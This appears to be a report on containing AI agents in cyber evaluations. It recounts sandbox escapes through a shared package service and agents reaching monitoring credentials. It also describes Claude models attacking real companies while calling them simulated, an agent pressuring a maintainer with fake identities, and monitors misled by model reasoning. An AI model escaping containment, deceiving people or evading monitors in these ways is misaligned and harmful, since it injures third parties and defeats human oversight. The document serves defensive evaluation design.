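OpenAI had cut off the agents' direct route to the internet but left an indirect one. An agent that can reach a service with internet access can also reach the internet, unless something reliably limits what the service will do for the agent. OpenAI relied on the package service to fetch only packages, but the agents found ways to make it do more. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) compares this incident with Anthropic's separate cases and treats both as failures to contain an evaluation, but warns against using them to estimate how often such failures happen.

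The runs were also less separate than they seemed. Each agent had its own sandbox, but anything it stored in the package service stayed there for other agents to find, even after its run ended. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the service and used it to regain administrator control. Such sharing also damages the measurement, because runs in which agents pool their discoveries are not independent trials.

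*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident, in which agents start using a channel that nobody assigned to them. Half of the agents had tasks they could not finish. A rule against using shared services did not stop agents from using them, so the study recommends leaving such services out of the sandbox. The study could not recreate the escape offline.

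OpenAI had also switched off safeguards for the test. Some had to be off, because a classifier that blocks dangerous cyber requests would hide the ability that ExploitGym measures. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations either. OpenAI could have kept those on, because a monitor that only observes doesn't stop the model from solving the task. As a result, a very capable model ran with less supervision than many of OpenAI's internal coding agents had.

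Better monitoring alone would not have been enough, because people had already seen several warnings.

| Warning | What people saw | What happened next | Days before the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | The leaders handling the July outage did not learn of the board | About 46 |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, traced to the evaluation | The run continued | 14 |
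| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the package service | Evaluations resumed two days later | 6 |

If OpenAI's rule had been to stop all runs after any contact between supposedly isolated ones, it would have halted the evaluation by 27 June. But if it had then restarted with the same kind of shared service, as it did in July, the halt might only have delayed the intrusion.

### How many layers are enough

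Suppose a sandbox sits inside a second barrier, and an agent gets past each in 1% of runs. If the two failures are independent, the agent gets past both in the same run with probability $0.01\times0.01=0.0001$, or once in 10,000 runs. By the same formula as pass@k, the chance that an agent escapes both barriers at least once in 20,000 independent runs is $1-0.9999^{20{,}000}$, or about 86%.

The layers may also share a flaw, such as reliance on the same login system. Suppose that each layer fails in 1% of runs, and that a tenth of those failures come from a shared flaw that opens both layers at once. The shared flaw then opens both layers in 0.1% of runs. The remaining failures coincide in $0.9\%\times0.9\%$ of runs, or about 0.008%, which brings the total to about 0.108%.

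| Design | Breaches per run | Expected breaches in 20,000 runs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1% | 200 | Over 99.99% |
| Two independent layers | 0.01% | 2 | 86% |
| Two layers, a tenth of failures shared | 0.108% | 22 | Over 99.99% |
| Three independent layers | 0.0001% | 0.02 | 2% |
| Three layers, a tenth of failures shared by all | 0.1% | 20 | Over 99.99% |

A third independent layer lowers the chance of a breach from 86% to 2%. If the third layer has the same flaw as the other two, it hardly helps.

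Shared information can do similar damage even if the layers have no flaw in common. Suppose the runs happen one after another, and the first agent to get past the inner layer posts its method where later agents can read it. Those agents then only have to get past the outer layer. On average, it takes 100 runs to breach the inner layer and another 100 to breach the outer one, so the first full breach comes after about 200 runs instead of 10,000. In a campaign of 500 runs, the chance of a breach rises from about 5% to about 96%. If the successful agent also posts its method for the outer layer, every later agent can get out. This resembles what happened in July, when a few agents made the main discoveries and hundreds used them.

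Stopping a run as soon as the inner layer fails reduces the risk of a breach. If a monitor catches nine in ten of these failures before the agent reaches the outer layer, an agent escapes both independent layers in 0.001% of runs, and the chance of a breach in 20,000 runs falls from 86% to 18%. This works only if the stopped agent has not already passed its method to others. Halting all runs until the fault is repaired is safer, because it also prevents other agents from exploiting the same fault.

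These calculations treat every run as independent, with the same odds of a breach. In practice, a layer either has a flaw that the agents can find or it doesn't, so breaches will tend to cluster. Many campaigns may have none while a few have hundreds.

The failure rates are also hard to establish. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 escape attempts without a success to support the claim that a layer fails at most 1% of the time. To keep the chance of any breach in 20,000 runs below 1%, the layers together can fail in no more than about one run in two million. Confirming this directly would take around six million attempts without a breach. Designers therefore have to test each layer separately, for example by starting the attacking agent outside the inner layer to test the outer one. They then have to argue from the design that the layers fail independently.

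### A procedure for the next campaign

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and its technical report on the incident announce changes that cover most of what a test designer needs to do. The table compares these changes with what went wrong.

| Step | What went wrong | OpenAI's announced change |
|---|---|---|
| Map what an agent can reach, directly or indirectly | The package service could reach the internet | High-risk runs may not reach the live internet even through other services |
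| Separate the runs | Agents exchanged messages through shared storage | Removed the package service from these environments, along with other potentially vulnerable shared services |
| Use independent layers | One compromised service opened a way out | Network controls around the sandbox and, separately, around the whole cluster |
| Keep credentials out | Many runs shared one set of credentials | Fewer standing privileges |
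| Test the boundary before each campaign | Earlier tests missed unknown flaws | Regular simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models |
| Watch actions and reasoning | The monitors did not cover these runs | Monitoring of all training by trial and reward, and all evaluations, that use tools and involve models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
| Name who must stop a run, and how fast | On-call staff let the run continue | Teams pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |

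*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (2026) simulated incidents of this kind under different controls. It found that blocking several of the steps an attack requires is safer than relying on one boundary, though it presents this as a practical conclusion, not a numerical forecast. It recommends treating agents in cyber evaluations as hostile and mapping every component they can reach, including package services, shared caches, the software that starts and manages runs, stored evaluation files and logging systems. For each component, the designer should check what else it can reach and whether an agent can leave something there that another agent will find.

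Removing credentials from the sandbox does not block access to services that work without them. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service, it stopped giving new runs the shared login, but agents could still write to the service without logging in, and they used this to create the second message board. A designer should therefore also check what a run can do without credentials. If a task needs a login, each run should get its own, which works only for that task and expires when the run ends.

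Monitoring is an independent layer only if an agent that breaks into the system can't also switch off the monitor. On 19 July, the secrets the agents could reach included credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the systems that control them. Monitoring tools and their logs should therefore be kept on separate machines with separate administrators.

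Before a campaign starts, the designer should have an agent try to break out of the sandbox. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package service. A new setting or software update can also open a gap in a boundary that used to hold. In October, OpenAI reported that its strongest models, working as red-team attackers, had escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between isolated tasks.

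If the model under test is more capable than the attacking model, it may find escape routes that the attacker missed. Using the model itself as the attacker solves this problem, but its first escape attempt then takes place behind barriers that only weaker models have tested. One precaution is to start with a few short, closely watched runs on a disconnected machine, and to increase the number of runs and the token budget only after these go well.

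### Watching a run and stopping it

In July, reading the agents' reasoning would probably have been enough to catch them, since they wrote openly about attacking a third party without permission. A later model might write less, but its actions would still leave evidence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends monitoring the whole sequence of actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request to an outside server each look ordinary alone. OpenAI's new system does this in stages. Small classifiers check the model's internal activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger models, which examine the reasoning and the tool calls.

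The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, according to OpenAI. That is a lot, but the incident contributed to a two-week pause in training OpenAI's latest models for deployment and kept other work on hold for longer.

OpenAI has tested the new monitors on recordings of the incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The replay seems to have started from a later escape, because OpenAI's chronology shows that agents reached the internet more than three days before the breach. The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour.

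A case from September is better evidence, because it happened during live training. A model reached the internet through a network misconfiguration. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The sandbox had failed again, but this time the people responsible found out while the run was still going. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reported another case in which an internal model tried to get past its sandbox's network limits. Designers should expect such attempts to continue.

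The September case also shows that a fast response is possible, but an alert is useful only if someone has to act on it. A written stopping rule should specify:

- the events that trigger it, such as contact between isolated runs, a connection outside the approved list, or the use of a credential that the task didn't supply;
- the person on duty who must stop the runs, without needing anyone's permission;
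- the deadline, after which the system stops the runs automatically;
- a different person who approves the restart, once the cause is known and repaired.

Under OpenAI's rule, the activity must now stop unless responders can show that the alert is false. On 27 June, it continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. The rule is already in force, but the company is still building the automatic shutdown for cases in which nobody responds. It has also promised to clarify who can approve a restart, which mattered a great deal on 7 July.

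In July, about two and a half days passed between the first message on the new board and the first breach of Hugging Face, so half an hour for the alert and half an hour for the decision would have been fast enough. But within a few hours of that first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. By the time responders stop one agent, others may already have its discoveries, so the rule should stop every run that could have been in contact with that agent.

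### What SandboxEscapeBench measured

Many test environments use containers as sandboxes. A container separates a program from others on the same machine, but the programs still share the core of the machine's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it a stronger barrier. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, March 2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether models can break out of containers.

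The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each one, the researchers set up a container with a known weakness, such as an unsafe setting or a documented software flaw. They told the agent to escape and read a file outside the container, but did not say which weakness to look for. The container ran inside a virtual machine with no known flaws, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside the virtual machine. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

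GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%. Both did well at the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, where a security professional could do each task in under half an hour. They succeeded 40% of the time at the middle level and never at the two hardest. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. The newer GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27% of its attempts, but in 92% of its failures it stopped before its budget ran out, so its score may understate its ability.

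The models also found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't intended. Two relied on default login details left in the virtual machine, which was supposed to be the secure outer layer. The researchers had overlooked this basic fault even though they were specialists building a test of containment.

Two months later, Marchand and colleagues reported in an update that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, solved every task at least once. It succeeded in about 84% of its attempts, with five attempts at each of 18 tasks. In all 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's own attack had crashed it. Part of the improvement may come from the budget, which was 40 times as large as in March. This matters little for a designer, since a determined agent in a long evaluation may also have a large budget.

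SandboxEscapeBench measures what a model can do when told to escape from an unmonitored container with a known weakness. In the July incident, by contrast, nobody had told the agents to escape, they found undocumented flaws, and their main way out was through a service that OpenAI had allowed them to use. A container that resisted all 18 attacks would still have left that route open. The benchmark is useful for finding weak configurations, but passing it doesn't show that a test environment is secure.

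Marchand and colleagues advise developers to assume that ordinary container isolation is insufficient. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a virtual machine as the minimum, with a container inside it. After the incident, OpenAI moved its high-risk runs into virtual machines. The escapes its red team reported in October suggest that virtual machines should not be the last barrier either.

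### How far to disconnect the test

The safest test environment has no connection to anything outside it. OpenAI has moved in this direction by building offline environments for its frontier models. Offline tests are less realistic, however. The missing internet connection can help a model recognise the test, and some abilities, such as researching a question on the live web, can't be tested properly offline.

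Disconnection can also give agents a reason to probe. The first notes in May came from agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach, and the model in Kovacs's report began probing when its permitted connection failed. Everything a task requires, including packages and documents, should therefore be inside the sandbox before the run starts.

How much risk to accept for the sake of realism depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether a model can exploit a software flaw, the tester needs the flawed program and some tools, and both can run offline. A success counts even if the model recognised the test. These tests usually run the model in its most dangerous configuration, with blocking safeguards off, so full disconnection is the right default. A failure could still be sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms, but connecting it to the internet to rule that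 out would be dangerous.

Realism matters more in a propensity evaluation, but testers can often achieve it with replayed sessions and simulated tools, without connecting the model to live systems. If a test needs the live web, testers can keep the production safeguards on and use a model that has already passed its offline tests.

A saved copy of the web is a compromise between live access and none, but it needs the same scrutiny as any other shared service. OpenAI lets its high-risk runs use a cached internet service only for specific workflows, and considers live access for other research case by case. In May, some agents had created content on Hugging Face through a web cache that also allowed live requests. A fixed copy stored separately for each run would prevent this, because it can't forward a request or carry a message to another agent.

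## When a system takes the real world for part of the test

An agent that gets out of its sandbox may not realise it has. If it believes everything it can reach is part of the test, it may attack a real company as readily as a fictional one. This happened several times in 2026. The agents were right that someone was testing them, but they treated real computers and people as part of the test.

### Three incidents in Anthropic's tests

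After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own cyber evaluations for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. All six were in test environments that Irregular, an outside company, had built for Anthropic.

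Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

| Model | How it came to a real system | What it made of the system | What it did |
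|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had nearly the same name as the fictional target | Recognised it as real but treated it as part of the exercise | Continued, copying user data and deleting an account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It tried to reach its target through PyPI, the public registry for Python software | Suspected that the registry was real, then decided it was simulated | Published a malicious package, which ran on 15 real systems |
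| Internal research model | Its target shut down, so it searched elsewhere | Took real systems for simulated ones until it recognised a company | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted actors. One scanner leaked login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's database.

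The research model was the newest of the three and the only one to stop by itself. Anthropic said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. A longer assessment that Anthropic published in September showed that the warning was justified. Anthropic had replayed the research model's run from the point where the model recognised the company, and the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If every further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, it would take about 120 actions to reach an even chance that the model had stopped. If the decisions were strongly correlated, the model might never have stopped.

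The number of incidents found also depended on how thoroughly Anthropic searched. The July search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

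### Did the models believe it?

In July, Anthropic accepted the models' written reasoning as a fair account of what they believed. It now thinks that was a mistake, and that Mythos 5 in particular interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The false prompt partly excuses the models. Suppose an agent trusts such a prompt to be right 99% of the time, then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the internet is real rise from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of only 17%. Even a 17% chance of attacking strangers is a good reason to stop, and a second independent sign of the same strength would raise it to 80%. Designers fill test environments with realistic details, which makes many signs weaker than these. But Mythos 5 was on the real internet for all but about the first 30 of its 1,881 actions, and never systematically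 tested whether what it saw was real.

Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its tool calls one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. In its reasoning during the run, the model had clearly made that judgement about 1% of the time. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies were answering a direct question and had not read the prompt's false statement, which would lead even a reasonable agent to discount some of the evidence.

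The replays are more informative, because Anthropic changed one thing in the record and watched whether the model's actions changed.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | Still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live and not a replica | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
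| Mythos 5 | A reminder of the task's scope, just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Acted against it in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | Acted against it in 23%, mostly by only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | Never acted against it |

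The first row covers the point when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. With the added signs, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it acted just as often. If it had been acting because it believed nothing was real, weakening that belief should have made it more careful. Mythos 5 seems to have needed to be nearly certain that a system was real before it would leave that system alone. In one replay it put the chance that the target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1% or 2% when asked why it was carrying on. If 5% was right, one in 20 such attacks would hit a real target.

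The belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was about permission. It recognised that the company was real, and in 75% of its answers it claimed to be authorised. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it always admitted that nobody had.

These replays have limits. They start from a record in which the model is already on a harmful course, and other models grade the outcomes. In the longer replays, another model also makes up the later tool results. Anthropic separately examined Mythos 5's activations and found occasional signs that the model represented the internet as real while writing that it was simulated. Anthropic treats this evidence as weak because the method can produce false readings.

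A model's mistaken belief can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped, and the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written about the harm. It is therefore safer to have a monitor judge each run both with and without the reasoning.

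### The institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although it had not told its agents that they were offline. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

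Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would act this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance had prevented it.

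AISI names several contributing factors:

- The agents were persistent, and some of the routes they found involved deceiving people, which nobody had told them to do.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had no solution within scope.
- The internet was open, and no monitor was watching the evaluation as it ran.
- Nobody had told the agents to stay away from real people. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

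Some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the misbehaviour.

In August, AISI was unsure how far the agents had believed they were in a fictional scenario. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza* reports that AISI's later analysis found that Mythos 5 often wrongly concluded its targets were simulated, but that telling it a real person was on the other side did not reduce how often it attacked. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's replays, in which a plain statement stopped the upload. The wording or placement of the statement may explain the difference, since Anthropic's scope reminder lost more than half its effect within three turns.

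### What a full simulation can show

TecnoAndroid also reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without an internet connection. Testers can still give an offline agent an outside world by simulating one. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes independent evaluations with simulated attacks. In these evaluations, Astra created fake identities and attempted supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that others rely on) against open-source maintainers.

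This is good evidence that Astra attempts such attacks in some simulated settings, but much weaker evidence of how often it would do so elsewhere. OpenAI's own results look very different. OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and Socket cites the company's figures, in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Whether a model stays within its scope evidently depends on the test, so neither result supports a general claim about that behaviour.

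Using a simulation also means that an agent is right when it excuses a harmful action by saying its environment is fake. Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the task could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written that something was fake. Mythos 5 usually wrote that the whole environment was fake, but in 24% of its harmful runs it accepted that the computers were real and took the people for bots or actors.

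These models would be harmless on the real internet only if they recognised it as real. In the bias formula, the simulation gives a lower bound on $b_T$, the failure rate when the system believes it is in a test. To estimate the risk in a real setting, the designer also needs $q$, the share of real sessions that the system takes for tests. Suppose Opus 5 faced the same impossible task on real networks and took the network for a simulation in one run in ten. If it behaved in those runs as it did in Anthropic's test, it would do serious harm in at least 3% of all runs.

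The value of $q$ can be far higher than one in ten. When Anthropic replayed the part of the research model's run in which it was considering whether the internet was real, the model wrongly concluded in 75% of replays that the internet was simulated. The false prompt presumably contributed. But if a model adopts the belief because it allows the model to continue, $q$ will also rise whenever a real system blocks the model from reaching its goal, so a designer can't treat $q$ as a fixed property of the model.

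### Operational failure or alignment failure

In its July account, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Five days later, AISI wrote that it had never seen "risks around autonomy and deception" appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The two organisations were describing different incidents, but Mythos 5 was mainly responsible for one set and caused the most worrying case in the other.

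Anthropic withdrew its interpretation in September and now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness, which it had already seen in milder forms. It still says that the models pursued only the task they had been given, never hid their actions and would not have caused the incidents in a properly isolated environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives that last point more weight and describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate model failures, since one partner had built all the environments.

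Operational and alignment failures can both contribute to the same incident, so it is useful to ask how much each explains. If the failure was mainly operational, correcting the false information should stop the behaviour, and other well-trained models in the same position should behave similarly. If it was mainly a failure of alignment, the behaviour is likely to persist after the correction, or differently trained models are likely to behave differently in the same environment.

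By this standard, the early Opus 4.6 is the clearest operational failure. After accidentally making its target unreachable, it tried to end the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and also broke into a third party's machine. It almost never considered that this machine might have nothing to do with the exercise. Opus 4.7 falls in between, because it stopped when it learned that it had no permission but hardly ever asked.

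Mythos 5 is the strongest case for an alignment failure, because it carried on while acknowledging that its target might be real. Its training is further evidence. Anthropic left some tasks that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible out of the released version's training, and now regards this as a mistake. It compared Mythos 5 with a version trained from the same midpoint on more of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, that version averaged about 2.8 and Mythos 5 about 4.1. The scores come from a model grader in simulated scenarios, but both models faced the same scenarios, so a false statement in the prompt can't account for the difference.

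Training may also explain why models tend to believe they are in a simulation, because much of it takes place in simulated environments, where that belief is correct. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found that the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that nothing was real. This behaviour became rarer as training went on, so Anthropic doesn't think training consistently rewarded it. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

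The best evidence on deception in AISI's incident would come from comparing agents that know they are writing to a person with agents that think they are writing to a program. An agent that lies only when it thinks it is writing to a program has made a mistake about its surroundings, while one that lies equally often in both cases is willing to deceive people. Mythos 5 attacked just as often when a real person was involved, which suggests a willingness to deceive people, though this finding comes from one model in one scenario.

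Anthropic has given METR wide access, including to its employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an independent investigation of at least eight weeks. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report from August. METR's November study of how Anthropic uses AI in its research is separate from the investigation (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). The case for misalignment in the incidents therefore still rests largely on Anthropic's own analysis, although that analysis goes against the company's earlier, more comfortable conclusion.

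### Writing a prompt that is true

A designer should check every statement in the prompt about the environment. If the prompt says there is no internet access, someone should try to reach the internet from every machine the agent can use, including the targets, since the research model got online through its targets. A false statement is worse than none, because it gives the agent a reason to dismiss any evidence that contradicts it. The prompt can also state that if the agent does reach the internet, something has gone wrong and it must stop.

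The prompt should state what is in scope, what is out of scope, and what the agent may use any internet access for. Anthropic's Siren test, which Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) dates to 24 November, shows how much this can help. Six Claude models worked on routine tasks in sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that six rules and a description of the sandbox cut boundary crossings by 68% to 96%. One rule was to stop and report if the model needed access it did not have. Mythos 5 still crossed the boundary in nearly a quarter of scenarios.

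Instructions can't replace containment. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in a set of AISI's cyber evaluations sometimes took actions that were out of scope or explicitly prohibited, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs. Since the effect of a reminder fades as an agent works, the harness could repeat the scope at regular intervals during a long run. But repetition makes the test less natural, and if the test measures whether an agent respects boundaries unprompted, reminders will lower the measured violation rate. A designer can run that test without reminders in a full simulation, and use reminders wherever the agent might reach a real system.

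All four Opus 4.7 runs went wrong because a made-up company shared its name with a real one. Before each campaign, testers should also search for every company, domain and software package that the scenario mentions. Internet standards reserve domain endings such as ".example" and ".test", which can never lead to a real site, but they are an obvious clue that the scenario is artificial. A domain that the tester owns is more convincing and nearly as safe.

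Finally, the agent needs a way to stop when it is unsure, and the designer has to confirm that it works. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. When the replay started from the moment the model found its target gone, the model ended the task within four turns every time. When it started from the model's later deliberation about whether the internet was real, the model ended the task within ten turns in only 40% of replays, so the exit is most useful if the agent knows about it from the start. In the Siren test, a tool for reporting weaknesses to the people running the sandbox reduced crossings by 7 to 33 percentage points.

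### When awareness prevents harm

An agent's ability to tell a test from real use makes measurements less reliable, but the agent also needs that ability to notice that it has left the test. The research model stopped because it recognised a real company, and it never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

More realistic tests can weaken this protection if they lead an agent to mistake more real sessions for tests. An agent that behaves worse when it thinks its actions have no consequences will then do more harm in real use, even though the tests measure that harm more accurately.

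Suspicion can also make an agent more careful. In the Siren test, the four newest models raised the possibility of a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios and misused what they found outside the sandbox in at most 1.6%. The two older models raised it less often, in 29% and 36% of scenarios, and misused what they found more often, in 12.7% and 25.8%. The researchers don't know whether the newer models' restraint came from suspicion or from training. If it came from suspicion, the models might be less careful when convinced that nobody is testing them.

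An agent could avoid much of the problem by assuming that anything it can't identify is real. That would make realistic tests safer, because the agent would be cautious when it was unsure. The assumption would not interfere with capability tests if the agent decided what it may attack by checking the list of authorised targets. It could then attack a listed machine at full strength and leave an unlisted one alone, whether or not it believed they were real. Opus 4.7's response to a clear prohibition suggests that some models can already follow such a rule when someone states it. However, Mythos 5 tended to drift back to its plan within a few turns, which shows that a model can also read the rule and then stop applying it.

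## Deciding what test results can support

After a test, a developer, outside evaluator or regulator has to decide what claims the result supports. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that unless testers counter the effects of evaluation awareness, their conclusions are not valid.

### Which conclusions survive recognition

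A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some conclusions much more than others. If the model demonstrates a dangerous ability, it has that ability even if it recognised the test, but a low failure rate may not carry over to real use.

Vishwarupe and colleagues add that a test can still support an upper limit on bad behaviour in real use if the test made that behaviour more likely than real use does. They treat a claim about real use as undetermined if the tester can't build a realistic counterpart to the test, perhaps because the task exists only as a test.

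A rough calculation shows why a failure should count for more than a pass. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency. The test exposes the tendency 90% of the time if the model doesn't recognise the test, and never if it does. A safe model fails by accident 1% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Chance that the model recognises the test | Chance that it is dangerous after a pass | Chance that it is dangerous after a failure |
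|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 6% | 83% |
| 80% | 8% | 67% |

If a model has an 80% chance of recognising the test, a pass barely changes the initial 10% probability that it has the harmful tendency, but a failure raises that probability to 67%. These figures assume that recognition only hides the tendency. If harmless models also misbehave in tests because they think nothing is real, a failure is weaker evidence than the table shows.

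In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of a bad result. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Part of the difference could come from the two models responding differently to tests. Withholding the model was still reasonable, since OpenAI would lose only one release to a false alarm, while a missed problem could harm its customers.

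### A result belongs to a model in a configuration

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of "treatment specification mismatch", where the system studied differs in version, configuration or means of access from the one people use. A new harness or system prompt is enough to cause one.

In OpenAI's experiments after the Hugging Face attack, the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its baseline in ExploitGym when the production harness and system prompt were used. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and writes that the tendency "can drop" this far, so the result may not be typical. OpenAI attributes the drop to the ChatGPT harness in one part of its technical report and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also gives a ratio without the underlying rates, so the fall could have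 been from 50% to below 0.5%, or from 1% to below 0.01%.

This is good news for someone deciding whether to release the product, because customers with the standard setup face a much smaller risk on tasks like these than the research runs suggest. Two further safeguards would apply. OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym, and an optional second model, which reviews actions that need extra permissions, would have caught most of the dangerous ones.

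The experiments don't show that the model itself has lost the tendency. OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result can't show which mattered. A customer may write a different prompt, and an instruction may lose its effect during a long task, as the scope reminder did with Mythos 5. The production setup may also have changed whether the model thought it was in a test. Someone deciding whether to continue training the model, or to let it run in a research cluster without these safeguards, should use the baseline rate.

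The product's safeguards can fail too. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found a possible way for Codex agents to get around security limits and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI has since patched it, but the two groups had not verified the fix.

### What reviewers wrote about their own confidence

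Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. According to the statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo thought it would need "substantial further experiments" to learn much about whether the model was aligned. Telling a developer that a clean result means little is part of an evaluator's job, so gentic.news overstates the problem when it concludes that the model's awareness had effectively stopped Apollo from doing its job. Opus 4.6 identified the UK institute's tests 80% of the time, and at that rate a pass carries hardly any weight, as the table above shows.

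METR reached a similar judgement when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. METR's main concern about the alignment assessment was evaluation awareness, and it rated its agreement with the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain".

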